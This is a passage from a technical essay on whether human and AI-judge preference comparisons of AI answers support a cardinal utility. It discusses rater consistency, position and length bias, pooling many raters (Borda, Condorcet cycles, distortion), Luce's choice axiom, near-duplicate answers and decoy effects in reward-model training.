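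Similarity between answers is a particular problem for AI outputs. Debreu's theorem requires intermediate answers, and the easiest way to produce them is to have a language model edit one answer a little at a time. Neighbouring answers in such a series are nearly identical, so a rater will easily see which is better, while answers from different series will be harder to compare. The choice frequencies might then satisfy the quadruple condition within a series but violate it between series. An experimenter could reduce the problem by rewriting every answer from scratch, so that all pairs are about equally different.

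### Asking the same rater twice

Developers rarely ask a rater to judge the same pair of AI answers twice. One exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studied whether people prefer answers that draw on a chatbot's memory of them. Its 87 participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of cases. Agreement was 74 per cent when they had originally called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

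We can translate these figures into choice frequencies under strong assumptions. If a rater picks one of two answers with frequency P on each occasion, independently, the two picks agree with probability P² + (1 − P)². Agreement of 68 per cent then corresponds to a frequency of 0.80. The frequency is 0.85 for pairs with a large stated difference and 0.71 for pairs with a slight one, so the log-odds for the large differences are about twice those for the slight ones. A cardinal utility needs this kind of pattern, in which a rater reverses more choices when the stated difference is smaller.

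The evidence is weak, though. The gap between 74 and 59 per cent is less than one and a half standard errors, even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, although they came from only ten people. The calculation also assumes that all pairs in a group have the same frequency and that nobody changed from a preference to a tie. A single repetition also can't distinguish noise from a lasting change of mind. If the raters came to dislike personal answers during those three days, their utilities changed, and utilities estimated from the pooled sessions would not be accurate for either session.

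Slight preferences were so unstable that only 291 pairs with a clear preference were kept for the memory-aware model. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict which answer a user will choose, but it removes evidence that is useful for measuring utility. Pairs in which the rater chooses one answer 60% to 80% of the time determine differences in utility more precisely than pairs in which the rater almost always chooses the same answer.

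People may be more consistent in judging other properties of answers. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators used a five-point scale to rate how similar two responses were. When they later rated some of the same pairs with the responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point. But on a five-point preference scale, a one-point change can switch which answer is preferred, so this result does not imply that preferences would be equally stable.

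Raters may not always know which response they chose. In an experiment with a different design, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) had 50 people pick the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice on a separate page. On four trials per person, the page showed the rejected response and described it as the one they had selected. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Many justified a choice they had not made. One had picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, and then praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

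Wu concludes that people partly construct their preferences while answering, instead of reporting preferences they already have. The swaps do not directly show this, since a participant could have a stable preference and still read carelessly or trust that the page shows the text they chose. In a questionnaire after the task, some participants described the swap even though they had not reported it at the time. The experiment also never offered the original choice again, so it gives no choice frequencies. However, it suggests that memory may be less of an obstacle with AI answers than it was with Davidson and Marschak's wagers, because people who overlook a swapped text moments after choosing are unlikely to remember every choice a week later.

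### Order, length and fatigue

The position of answers on the screen can make a rater's choices cyclic even when the rater has no preference. Suppose three answers, a, b and c, are equally good, but the rater picks whichever they read first 73 per cent of the time. If a always comes before b, b before c, and c before a, the rater will usually pick a over b, b over c, and c over a. Wu cites an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They favoured the rightmost pair over the leftmost by almost four to one, and none mentioned its position.

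Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes this cycle, but it can still distort the utility differences. Baldassi and colleagues offer a more exact correction, which treats the first option as the incumbent. They assume that the probability of switching to the other option is the Bradley–Terry frequency multiplied by a bias factor, which can differ from pair to pair but must be the same whichever option comes first. Suppose a rater switches to a 60 per cent of the time when b comes first, and to b 30 per cent of the time when a comes first. The bias factor cancels when we divide the first figure by the second, leaving a ratio of 2 and a utility difference of log 2, or 0.69. Averaging over the two orders would instead give a frequency of 0.65 and a difference of 0.62. A developer who records the order of every pair can therefore recover the utility differences, provided that the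 assumption about the bias is correct.

Unlike order, length is a property of the answer. A rater who likes long answers has a higher utility for them, which violates no transitivity condition. Length causes a problem if it also affects the noise. Two answers of a thousand words are harder to compare than two of fifty, so for the same difference in quality, the rater may choose the better answer with frequency 0.60 in the long pair and 0.80 in the short one. The distances in He and Natenzon's model have the same effect.

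Fatigue also adds noise, but it does less harm if it affects all pairs equally. Suppose a rater judges carefully half the time and guesses the other half, and the experimenter shows the pairs in random order. Every choice frequency is then the average of the careful frequency and one half. A larger utility difference still gives a higher frequency, so the quadruple condition holds if it held for the careful choices. The product rule, however, fails. If the careful rater picks the better of two neighbouring answers with frequency 0.88, the average is 0.69, and for answers two steps apart it is 0.74, whereas the product rule would predict 0.83. A developer who found this discrepancy might wrongly reject a cardinal utility, when only the assumption of a logistic curve is wrong.

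The students in Davidson and Marschak's experiment became more consistent with practice: the share of cyclical triples fell from 13.4 per cent in the first session to 7.4 per cent in the third, although no pair of wagers appeared twice. The sessions lasted under an hour and were spaced over several days, so the results are weak evidence about a rater who works through hundreds of long answers in a day. But they show that the noise can change during an experiment. If an experimenter tests one set of pairs early and another late, the later pairs may appear further apart in utility only because the rater has learned to choose more consistently.

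### Cycles among AI answers

Evidence of cycles in how one person judges AI answers is hard to find. Papers on training often cite older research instead. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses Tversky's 1969 paper as evidence of cyclical patterns in human feedback, but his participants chose between gambles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences.

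Large comparison datasets do not fill this gap. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) collects 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. Preferences in the largest of its three sources are inferred from Reddit and Stack Exchange scores, which combine many users' votes. Finding a cycle in one person's choices requires knowing who made each choice and having that person compare all three pairs among the same three answers.

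Researchers have looked for cycles more often in AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of people. An average rate of cycles can hide large differences between prompts. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), AI judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Depending on the judge, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. For the document with the most cycles, 17 of the 56 triples (30.4 per cent) were cyclical.

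*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) uses a standard measure for such counts, the coefficient of consistency. It equals 1 minus the number of cyclical triples divided by the largest number possible. Eight options allow at most 20 cyclical triples, so the worst document has a coefficient of 0.15, while random choices would average 0.30. The coefficient has the same weakness as Davidson and Marschak's count, because it does not distinguish a noisy judge with a utility from a judge without one.

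*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) addresses this weakness by comparing the number of strong transitivity violations in language models' choices with the number that noise alone would produce. There were too many violations to attribute to a single ranking with independent noise, even with the prompt and the order of presentation held fixed. Several rankings predicted the choices better than one, much as Regenwetter and his colleagues proposed for people. These findings are about language models, and human raters may differ.

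There appears to be no published test of the quadruple condition on individual people judging AI outputs. A test would be feasible if it focused on a likely violation, such as the earlier example of an answer a, a copy b with a typo, and two unrelated answers c and d. If P(a,c) were 0.48 and P(b,d) 0.60, as in that example, about 140 judgements of each pair would separate the two frequencies by two standard errors. The test also needs the frequencies for a over b and c over d, for a total of about 560 judgements. One rater could make them over several weeks, with other prompts in between to make the repetitions harder to recognise.

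## Pooling the choices of many raters

The theorems so far describe one chooser, but training data mix the choices of many raters, often with a single judgment per pair. Developers usually fit one set of scores to all of them. The frequency with which a beats b in such data is an average over raters:

P(a,b) = average over raters i of F(uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(b)).

Pooled frequencies give a very strong preference little more weight than a fairly strong one, because the logistic link function F flattens out. The first two units of utility difference raise a rater's frequency from 0.50 to 0.88, and all further units together add only 0.12. If F were a straight line, averaging the frequencies would amount to averaging the utility differences, and pooled data would measure how much better a is for raters on average.

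### A slight majority against a strong minority

Suppose nine raters in ten prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and the tenth prefers B by 20. Assume for now that the units are comparable between people and that everyone always picks the answer they prefer. The pooled frequency for A is 0.9, so the Bradley–Terry model scores A higher by log 9, or 2.2. But the average utility difference is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so B is better on average. If the tenth rater preferred B by only 0.2, the frequency would still be 0.9, but A would be better on average by 0.88. In the first case, adding logistic noise to the raters' choices lowers the frequency to 0.66, but A still scores higher.

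*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a similar case, in which a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of the company's customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This saves most users a little time but seriously harms the few who need the grant.

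Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm, however many such comparisons it has, can always recover even the ranking of answers by average utility. They also give a condition under which the usual method recovers that ranking. Each rater's utility for an answer can deviate from the answer's average, but the deviations must be independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Raters can then disagree a great deal without misleading the developer. The condition fails for A and B, because a few raters have much stronger feelings about one answer than anyone has about the other.

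### Scores that describe no rater

Even if each rater's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, their pooled choices need not. Suppose half the raters have utilities (3, 0, −3) for a, b and c, and the other half are indifferent. Pooling their choices gives P(a,b) = P(b,c) = 0.726 and P(a,c) = 0.749. By the product rule, P(a,c) should be 0.876, but the pooled probability cannot exceed 0.75 because the indifferent raters split evenly between a and c.

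The pooled choices still satisfy strong transitivity, so a utility of differences still fits them, with b halfway between c and a. That position is correct for the raters who have a preference, but the size of the gaps doesn't match any rater's. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put neighbouring answers 0.71 apart, while half the raters have a gap of 3 and the other half have no gap.

Pooled data can also give a middle utility t that no rater has. For example, the reader from the first section, who mainly wants the truth about the sky, might have utilities (4, 3, 0) for a, b and c, so that t = 0.75. The teacher, who needs something to read aloud, might have utilities (4, 1, 0), so that t = 0.25. If the pool has equal numbers of such readers and teachers, a is chosen over b 84 per cent of the time, and b is chosen over c equally often. The pooled data therefore give t = 0.5.

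In that case 0.5 is at least correct for the average utilities. But suppose teachers care three times as much, with utilities (12, 3, 0). The averages are then (8, 3, 0), which puts b at t = 0.375. The pooled frequencies are 0.87 for a over b and 0.95 for b over c, so any utility of differences must place b in the upper half. This is wrong for the average rater, even though the data pass every test that three answers allow.

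### Majority cycles

Sometimes no utility fits the pooled choices. The rater with three moods described earlier chose a over b, b over c, and c over a, each two thirds of the time. The same frequencies arise if each mood's ranking belongs to a different third of the raters, so majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century. Each rater is consistent and may well have a cardinal utility, but the group doesn't even have an ordinal one.

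*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures the conflict by adding the log-odds around the cycle. If the log-odds were differences between scores, they would add up to zero, but here they total 3 log 2, or about 2.08. A developer who fits the Bradley–Terry model anyway gets three equal scores, as if all the raters had been indifferent.

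If three raters rank three answers at random, a majority cycle appears in one case out of 18. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that, with three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. The proof covers random rankings and a model in which some answers are more popular than others. Real raters probably agree more about which answers are bad than the proof assumes, and a cycle among answers that nobody would use does little harm. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how often cycles affect the best answers.

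### The Borda count and majority winners

When no scores fit the pooled frequencies exactly, the fitted scores can only approximate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if raters compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the average frequency with which raters pick an answer over the others. This is because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score is predicted to win more often against every opponent, so it must also have more actual wins.

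The Borda count can rank one answer above another even when most raters prefer the second. Suppose three raters out of five rank the answers a, b, c and the other two rank them b, c, a. Then a beats both b and c with frequency 0.6, and b always beats c. The Borda counts are 0.6 for a, 0.7 for b and 0.2 for c. The fitted score of b is 0.31 higher than that of a, which predicts that raters will pick b over a in 58 per cent of comparisons, but they actually pick a in 60 per cent. This isn't obviously a bad result, since two raters rank a last and none ranks b last. Whether b has the higher average utility depends on the size of the utility differences between the answers, which the rankings do not show.

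An answer such as a, which a majority prefers to each of the others, is called a Condorcet winner. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend the usual method by showing that it ranks such a winner first when exactly one rater has judged each pair. In that case, an answer's Borda count is the share of its comparisons that it won, so an answer that won all of them ranks first.

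The theorem is correct, but it concerns the winner in the recorded choices, where each majority consists of one person. In the example with five raters, suppose one rater, chosen independently at random, judges each pair. Then a wins both its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, b wins both of its own with probability 0.40, and the choices form a cycle with probability 0.24. The method would therefore rank b first more often than a, even though most raters prefer a.

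Xiao and colleagues themselves call the agreement with majorities largely incidental, a result of the cost of collecting more labels. When several raters judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose keeping only the majority's choice before fitting. The scores then rank answers by how many others they beat (the Copeland rule), and answer a comes first. But a majority of 51 per cent now counts the same as one of 99 per cent, so the change protects the ranking by discarding the frequencies needed to determine a cardinal utility.

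Mixtures can also arise because raters follow different instructions. In one part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, raters picked the more helpful answer, and in another they picked the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and a third on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 3.7 per cent of cases, the model trained on helpfulness in 52.4 per cent, and the pooled model in 25.1 per cent.

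They also trained reward models that return a range of possible scores for each answer. Ranking answers by the low end of that range reduced the pooled figure to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions. But when each pair has only one anonymous choice, the width of the range depends partly on the model's assumed statistical form.

### Features shared by all raters

So far each answer has had its own score. Reward models calculate scores from features, which can make the compromise worse. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study scores that are weighted sums of fixed features and ask whether the fitted scores satisfy two axioms:

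- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers one answer to another, it gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some weights would produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the fitted scores produce that ranking.

When every answer has its own score, the Bradley–Terry fit satisfies the first axiom but not the second. Ge and colleagues prove that when the scores are weighted sums, the fit fails both axioms, and so do fits that replace the logistic formula with other common convex penalties.

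We can see why by putting numbers into their construction. Let the features be detail and warmth, with a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). Sixty per cent of raters give detail a weight of 1 and warmth a weight of 3, so they rank the answers a, b, c from best to worst. The others give detail a weight of −1 and warmth a weight of 0, so they rank them c, b, a. Each answer has a near-copy with 0.01 less detail, and the copy of c also has 0.005 more warmth. Everyone prefers this copy to c, the majority because it is warmer and the minority because it is less detailed.

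Evenly spaced scores, about 0.27 apart, fit the comparisons among a, b and c. A weight of 0.27 on detail and zero on warmth produces this spacing. The copies hardly change these weights because they are close to the originals. The copy of c has less detail than c, so it gets a lower score, even though every rater prefers the copy. Ge and colleagues construct another rule for weighted sums that satisfies both axioms. A large network that learns its own features is more flexible than their model, so it does not necessarily make this mistake.

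Adding features may also reveal conflicts that were hidden before. Dong and colleagues set aside the error that the randomness of choices makes unavoidable and split the rest of a reward model's error into two parts. The embedding loss comes from answers that the features do not distinguish. The agreement cost comes from pooled preferences that no scores can fit, even after those answers are merged. In the three-way cycle, suppose the features do not distinguish a from c. Raters pick b over a a third of the time and over c two thirds of the time, so b appears to tie with the merged answer, and equal scores fit perfectly. Adding a feature that separates a from c reveals the cycle. All the error then moves from the embedding loss to the agreement cost, and the total stays the same.

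In experiments on joke ratings, sushi rankings and simulated choices, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total error at an intermediate number of features. This must result from how the experiments estimated or restricted the scores. Adding features can't raise the error of the best possible scores, because the larger set can still reproduce any scores the smaller one allows. Dividing the error still shows that a reward model can fit the comparisons it can distinguish while raters disagree in ways its features don't capture.

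### The cost of not knowing the average utility

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much average utility a developer can lose by training on pooled comparisons. They assume that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that a rater picks x over y with log-odds β(u(x) − u(y)), with the same β for everyone. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted model could reach to the average utility of the model the method produces.

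They prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

even with unlimited raters. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10. The bound gets worse as raters become more consistent, because a consistent choice carries less information about how much the rater cares.

Their proof uses a population like the one in the first example. Let β = 5, and suppose a fifth of raters value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0. The remaining raters value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority's strong preference for a almost exactly offsets the majority's weak preference for the other answers, so raters pick each answer in every pair about half the time. Answer a has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the pooled frequencies don't distinguish a from the rest. A developer can therefore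 only guess, and if there are many answers, will usually choose one with an average utility of 0.08.

Standard RLHF does worse than this limit. Its worst-case distortion for large β is at least about β, twice the limit, and can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the model close to its starting point. The fitted scores are then most accurate for the pairs raters compared most often, but the model may have to choose between answers they rarely compared. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a model whose answers would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any other permitted model, and it does this without fitting scores. These guarantees are for the worst population, and a typical one may lose much less.

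Knowing something about each rater helps reduce distortion. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the model answer differently depending on the user's groups, which may overlap. With one comparison per user, their method achieves the same limit on distortion within every group at once. Distortion gets close to 1 in groups whose members nearly all share a favourite answer, if the model is free to give it. They tested the method by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning.

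### How often raters agree

Agreement between raters of AI outputs varies widely with the task. The table gives a chance-corrected coefficient of agreement and, where available, the share of cases in which two raters made the same choice. The coefficient is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Source | What raters compared | Agreement between two raters | Coefficient |
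|---|---|---|---|
| *TaP* (2025) | Answers to 300 prompts | Nearly 80% | |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) | 5,651 pairs of research reports | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) | 400 pairs of dialogues about dementia care | | 0.52 |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) | Persuasiveness of arguments | 56.0% | 0.12 |

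Three experts judged each pair of research reports, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of the pairs. The agreement coefficient was 0.50 for reports on law and 0.35 for reports on the arts, so disagreement varies by subject even within one dataset.

These figures don't show whether raters want different things or choose inconsistently. If all pairs were alike, agreement of 71.4 per cent would mean that 83 per cent of the pooled choices for each pair went to the more popular report. Every rater might pick that report 83 per cent of the time, or 83 per cent of raters might always pick it and the rest never. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with their own earlier choices only 68 per cent of the time, so inconsistency alone could produce disagreement of this size, although the task was different.

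### Repeated judgments by identified raters

Asking each rater the same question twice can distinguish the two explanations. In the population where half the raters have utilities (3, 0, −3) and half are indifferent, raters would repeat their first choice between a and b 70 per cent of the time. If every rater instead chose a over b with the pooled frequency of 0.726, they would repeat it 60 per cent of the time. With about a hundred raters each judging the pair twice, these figures would differ by two standard errors, provided the raters don't simply remember their first choice.

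Different comparisons by the same rater also help. In the example from Gölz and colleagues, a rater who has picked *a* over one answer will pick it over another 62 per cent of the time, while for every other answer the figure is 50 per cent. This singles out *a* but doesn't show whether a minority loves it or hates it, since the correlation is the same in both cases. A third comparison distinguishes them, because 24 per cent of raters would pick *a* all three times if a minority loves it, and 19 per cent if a minority hates it. A sufficiently elaborate method could use such correlations, as Gölz and colleagues note, but RLHF and Nash learning do not.

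With enough judgments from each rater, a developer could fit a separate utility for every person and average them. Strong preferences are still hard to measure. In the first example, B is better on average only if the tenth rater prefers it by more than 9 units. Under the logistic formula, a rater with a gap of 9 picks A about once in 8,100 choices. To be 95 per cent confident that the gap is larger, the developer would need about 24,000 choices from that rater, all for B. Including answers of intermediate quality would reduce this number, because they divide the gap into smaller steps.

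Averaging also requires a common unit, which cannot be inferred from choices alone because a more careful rater looks like one who cares more. Gölz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming the same β for everyone. A developer could instead rescale each rater's utilities so that their best answer has 1 and their worst has 0. But if A and B are the only answers, every rater would then have a gap of 1 between them, and A's average utility would be higher by 0.8. Comparing averages would then give the same result as a majority vote.

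## Whether an answer's value depends on what it is shown with

Training uses the same score for an answer regardless of which other answers the language model could have written. This makes sense only if the score doesn't depend on which other answers raters saw with it. But raters who prefer answer a to answer b might choose differently when answer c is also shown. And a developer who compares b mostly with c may get different scores from one who compares it mostly with a.

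### Luce's choice axiom

In 1959 Luce proposed a rule that connects choices from different option sets. Write P(x; T) for the probability that a rater chooses x from the set T, and let S be a smaller set inside T. The axiom is

P(x; T) = P(S; T) × P(x; S),

where P(S; T) is the probability that the choice from T is one of the answers in S. It is as if the rater first decided whether to choose from S, and then chose within S as though nothing else were on offer.

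Now take two answers x and y in S, write the equation for each, and divide one by the other. P(S; T) cancels, which leaves

P(x; T) / P(y; T) = P(x; S) / P(y; S).

The odds of choosing x over y are therefore the same in every option set that contains both, including the set of just those two. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. It is a different condition from the independence of factors in Debreu's additive theorem.

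Luce also showed that constant odds give each answer a strength. Yellott (1977) restates this result in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. The axiom holds if and only if each answer x has a positive strength v(x) such that P(x; S) equals v(x) divided by the sum of the strengths in S. The strengths are unique up to multiplication by a constant, so their logarithms are unique up to an added constant. For sets of two, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If the logarithms are used as scores, and a, b and c score 2, 1 and 0, a rater who sees all three picks them 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent of the time. The odds of a over b are 2.72, the same as when the rater sees only those two.

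### Near-duplicate answers

Debreu objected to the axiom in 1960 with an example about records. Suppose a music lover has no preference between two conductors' recordings of a Beethoven symphony, and picks a Debussy quartet over either one 60 per cent of the time. The strengths are then 1.5 for the Debussy and 1 for each Beethoven recording, so the axiom predicts a 43 per cent chance of Debussy when all three are on offer. But a second recording of the symphony is no reason to want Debussy less, so we would expect the figure to stay near 60 per cent. Economists usually make the same point with a commuter who can take a car, a red bus or a blue bus.

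Near-duplicates are likely among AI answers because one language model often writes all of them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that two chatbot responses to a prompt may often be very close to each other.

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, show that adding a near-copy of one answer can reverse the order of the scores even when raters' tastes stay the same. Suppose 60 per cent of raters want a detailed answer and 40 per cent want a short one. With one answer of each kind, the detailed one scores higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Now add a second detailed answer, nearly identical to the first. The raters who want detail split evenly between the two, so the shares are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. To match these shares under Luce's formula, each detailed answer must score lower than the short one by log(0.4/0.3), or 0.29.

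The more often the language model already writes the popular kind of answer, the more likely the reversal becomes, because popular answers then split the votes of the raters who prefer them. Xu and colleagues derive the exact condition for the reversal with these two types of rater. If the language model writes the popular kind 80 per cent of the time and raters choose from four of its answers, the unpopular kind gets the higher score whenever less than 66 per cent of raters prefer the popular kind. The reversal does not occur when raters choose between only two answers.

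They also tested this on real text. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and GPT-4 simulated the raters, with instructions to prefer a concise answer 30 per cent of the time and an informative one otherwise. The simulated raters picked a GPT-4 answer in about 70 per cent of cases, whether the set held one answer from each model or three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Under Luce's axiom, they would have picked a GPT-4 answer from the larger set 88 per cent of the time. A reward model trained on the pairs chose correctly in around 70 per cent of test cases, while one trained on the sets of four did so in less than 50 per cent. The reward model result is informative, but the simulated raters violated the axiom because of their instructions, so the violation is not evidence about people.

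Some training methods have trouble with near-duplicates even when raters see only pairs. Inclusive learning, for example, scores an answer by the logarithm of the probability that the language model writes it. Suppose again that 60 per cent of raters prefer one message to another, but the popular message has ten possible wordings and the other has a hundred. Each popular wording should be 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one, so the popular message gets a total probability of 15/115, or 13 per cent. Xu and colleagues expect such methods to favour long answers, because these can be worded in more ways.

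### What choices from three answers add to pairs

Thurstone's account of noise, in which a rater picks the answer with the highest perceived value, explains why near-duplicates violate the axiom. Luce's formula follows if the errors in those values are independent and have a Gumbel distribution. But two wordings of one answer will share most of their error. For example, a rater who happens to favor detail that day will overrate both wordings of a detailed answer.

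Even when the errors are independent, pairwise choices leave their distribution open. The mirror image of the Gumbel distribution provides an easy example. Gumbel errors are occasionally large overestimates, while mirrored ones are occasionally large underestimates. The difference between two errors has the same logistic distribution either way, so the two kinds of noise predict identical choices from every pair. They part ways as soon as the rater sees three answers. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c:

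| Errors | a over b | b over c | a over c | a from all three | b from all three | c from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Mirrored Gumbel | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.702 | 0.245 | 0.053 |

The worst of three answers can win only if the rater greatly overrates it or underrates both of the others, and mirrored noise makes such a win rarer. A developer who applied Luce's formula to the last three figures of the second row would put b at t = 0.59, although its true position is 0.50.

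Yellott proves that if the errors are independent and all follow the same distribution, only a Gumbel distribution satisfies Luce's axiom for both pairs and triples. For pairs alone, other distributions also satisfy it. So binary data can fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly and still not show how the rater would choose from three answers. Choices from larger sets do not always identify the error distribution either. *A note on equivalent Thurstone models* shows that for any number n, there are two error distributions that give the same predictions for all sets of up to n options but different predictions for sets of n + 1. The normal distribution, which Thurstone used, is an exception because no other distribution of independent errors reproduces all its predictions for pairs.

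Yellott also derives Luce's axiom from a weaker premise. A person should presumably be as likely to choose coffee when offered one cup each of coffee, tea and milk as when offered three identical cups of each. Among models with independent errors, only those with Gumbel errors guarantee this for any number of cups of each drink. Luce's axiom is therefore plausible when every option has equally many copies, but Debreu's objection applies when only some options are copied. A language model is unlikely to produce equally many copies of each answer.

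All these results require the errors to be independent. Yellott sees no hope of identifying the distribution of the errors from choices if the errors can be correlated.

### Decoys and compromises

Near-duplicates are an extreme case of the similarity effect, in which a new option takes choices mainly from the options most like it. Trueblood (2013), in *Not Just for Consumers*, lists it with two other effects central to research on consumer choice. In the attraction effect, a decoy helps the option it resembles. In the compromise effect, an option gains when a new one makes it the middle choice.

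*Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard decoy experiment, which dates from 1982. One group chooses between two options, neither of which is better in every respect. A second group also sees a decoy, which is worse than one option (the target) in every respect but not worse than the other (the competitor) in every respect. With AI answers, the target could be accurate but long, the competitor short with a small error, and the decoy longer and slightly less accurate than the target. If raters who see the decoy choose the target more often, the decoy has made the target look better.

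The attraction effect is harder to reconcile with a utility than the similarity effect is. Correlated errors can explain why a near-copy takes choices from the original without any change in utilities. But if a rater always picks the answer with the highest perceived value, a new answer can only take choices from the others, so a decoy that raises the target's share must have changed how the rater perceives the target or its competitor. Suppose raters choose the target and competitor equally often without the decoy, but choose the target 1.5 times as often as the competitor with it. The score difference rises from 0 to 0.41, and the choices don't establish either figure as the true one.

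Written answers probably do not produce strong attraction effects. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) starts from the hypothesis that attraction is stronger for attributes that people can compare as quantities, and few raters see accuracy or clarity that way. The paper also discusses the opposite, a repulsion effect, in which the decoy lowers the target's share. A similar effect could occur if an obvious mistake in one answer made a rater suspicious of another answer with the same wording.

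### Tests with AI systems and with people

The most thorough recent test of the axiom concerns an AI system's own choices. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) made 299,463 calls to Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. They preregistered their hypotheses. Their main outcome was the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one, measured on texts where both had a non-negligible probability.

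Every kind of added label shifted these log-odds, typically by 0.20 to 0.52 on the two main datasets after allowing for the model's random variation. Even a label from an unrelated subject, which itself got almost no probability, shifted them by at least 0.20. The shifts grew steadily with the length of the list and reached about 1 with 255 labels. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a shift of 1 is the difference between choosing an answer 50 and 73 per cent of the time.

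To test near-duplicates, Rajput and colleagues added a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label's average probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas Luce's axiom predicted about 0.49. But the paraphrase took only a third of the probability that went to the two wrong labels, and perfect substitutes would have shared it equally. A label similar to the wrong one also took probability from it, as the similarity effect predicts, and there was no sign of attraction.

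Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label almost eliminated the shifts, but this method identified the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often. Rajput and colleagues also tested a model that scores each label separately and then converts the scores to probabilities. This model nearly satisfied Luce's axiom, and the paraphrase drew probability away from the correct label, as expected under the axiom. Reward models also score each answer separately, so their scores conform to the axiom whether or not the raters' choices do.

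These results concern one system's choices between labels, and human raters may behave differently. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests something closer to rating. An AI judge sees answers A and B first with C and then with D, and a violation is counted if its preference between A and B reverses. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) reports surveys in which people saw a picture of food and chose the most similar of three or four others. Judging similarity is different from expressing a preference, though, and a direct test with people choosing among AI answers is hard to find.

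Such a test would need few ratings for near-duplicates. If raters pick a over b 60 per cent of the time, the axiom predicts that they will pick a 43 per cent of the time once a reworded copy of b joins the set, while full substitution predicts 60 per cent. About 70 choices from each set would separate the two predictions by two standard errors.

### Rankings split into pairs

Developers commonly split rankings of several answers, such as those collected for InstructGPT, into pairs. Whether this is harmless depends on how raters produce a ranking. If a rater forms one perceived value for each answer and sorts by it, the order of any two answers depends only on their own values. Each order then occurs as often as it would in a separate comparison, even if the set contains near-duplicates. In the example from Xu and colleagues, 60 per cent of the rankings would then put each detailed answer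 above the short one, which is the correct share.

Recording only the winner loses this advantage. Suppose a developer counts the winner as having beaten every other answer in the set. The short answer then beats a given detailed one in 40 per cent of sets and loses to it in 30 per cent, so it appears better. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), which simulates voters choosing among AI agents, counts a pair as zero whenever a third agent wins, because one cannot tell from the vote how the pair compares. This accurately records what the voter reported, but it doesn't correct the bias. With +1 for a win by the detailed answer and −1 for a win by the short one, the average is −0.1, whereas full rankings give +0.2.

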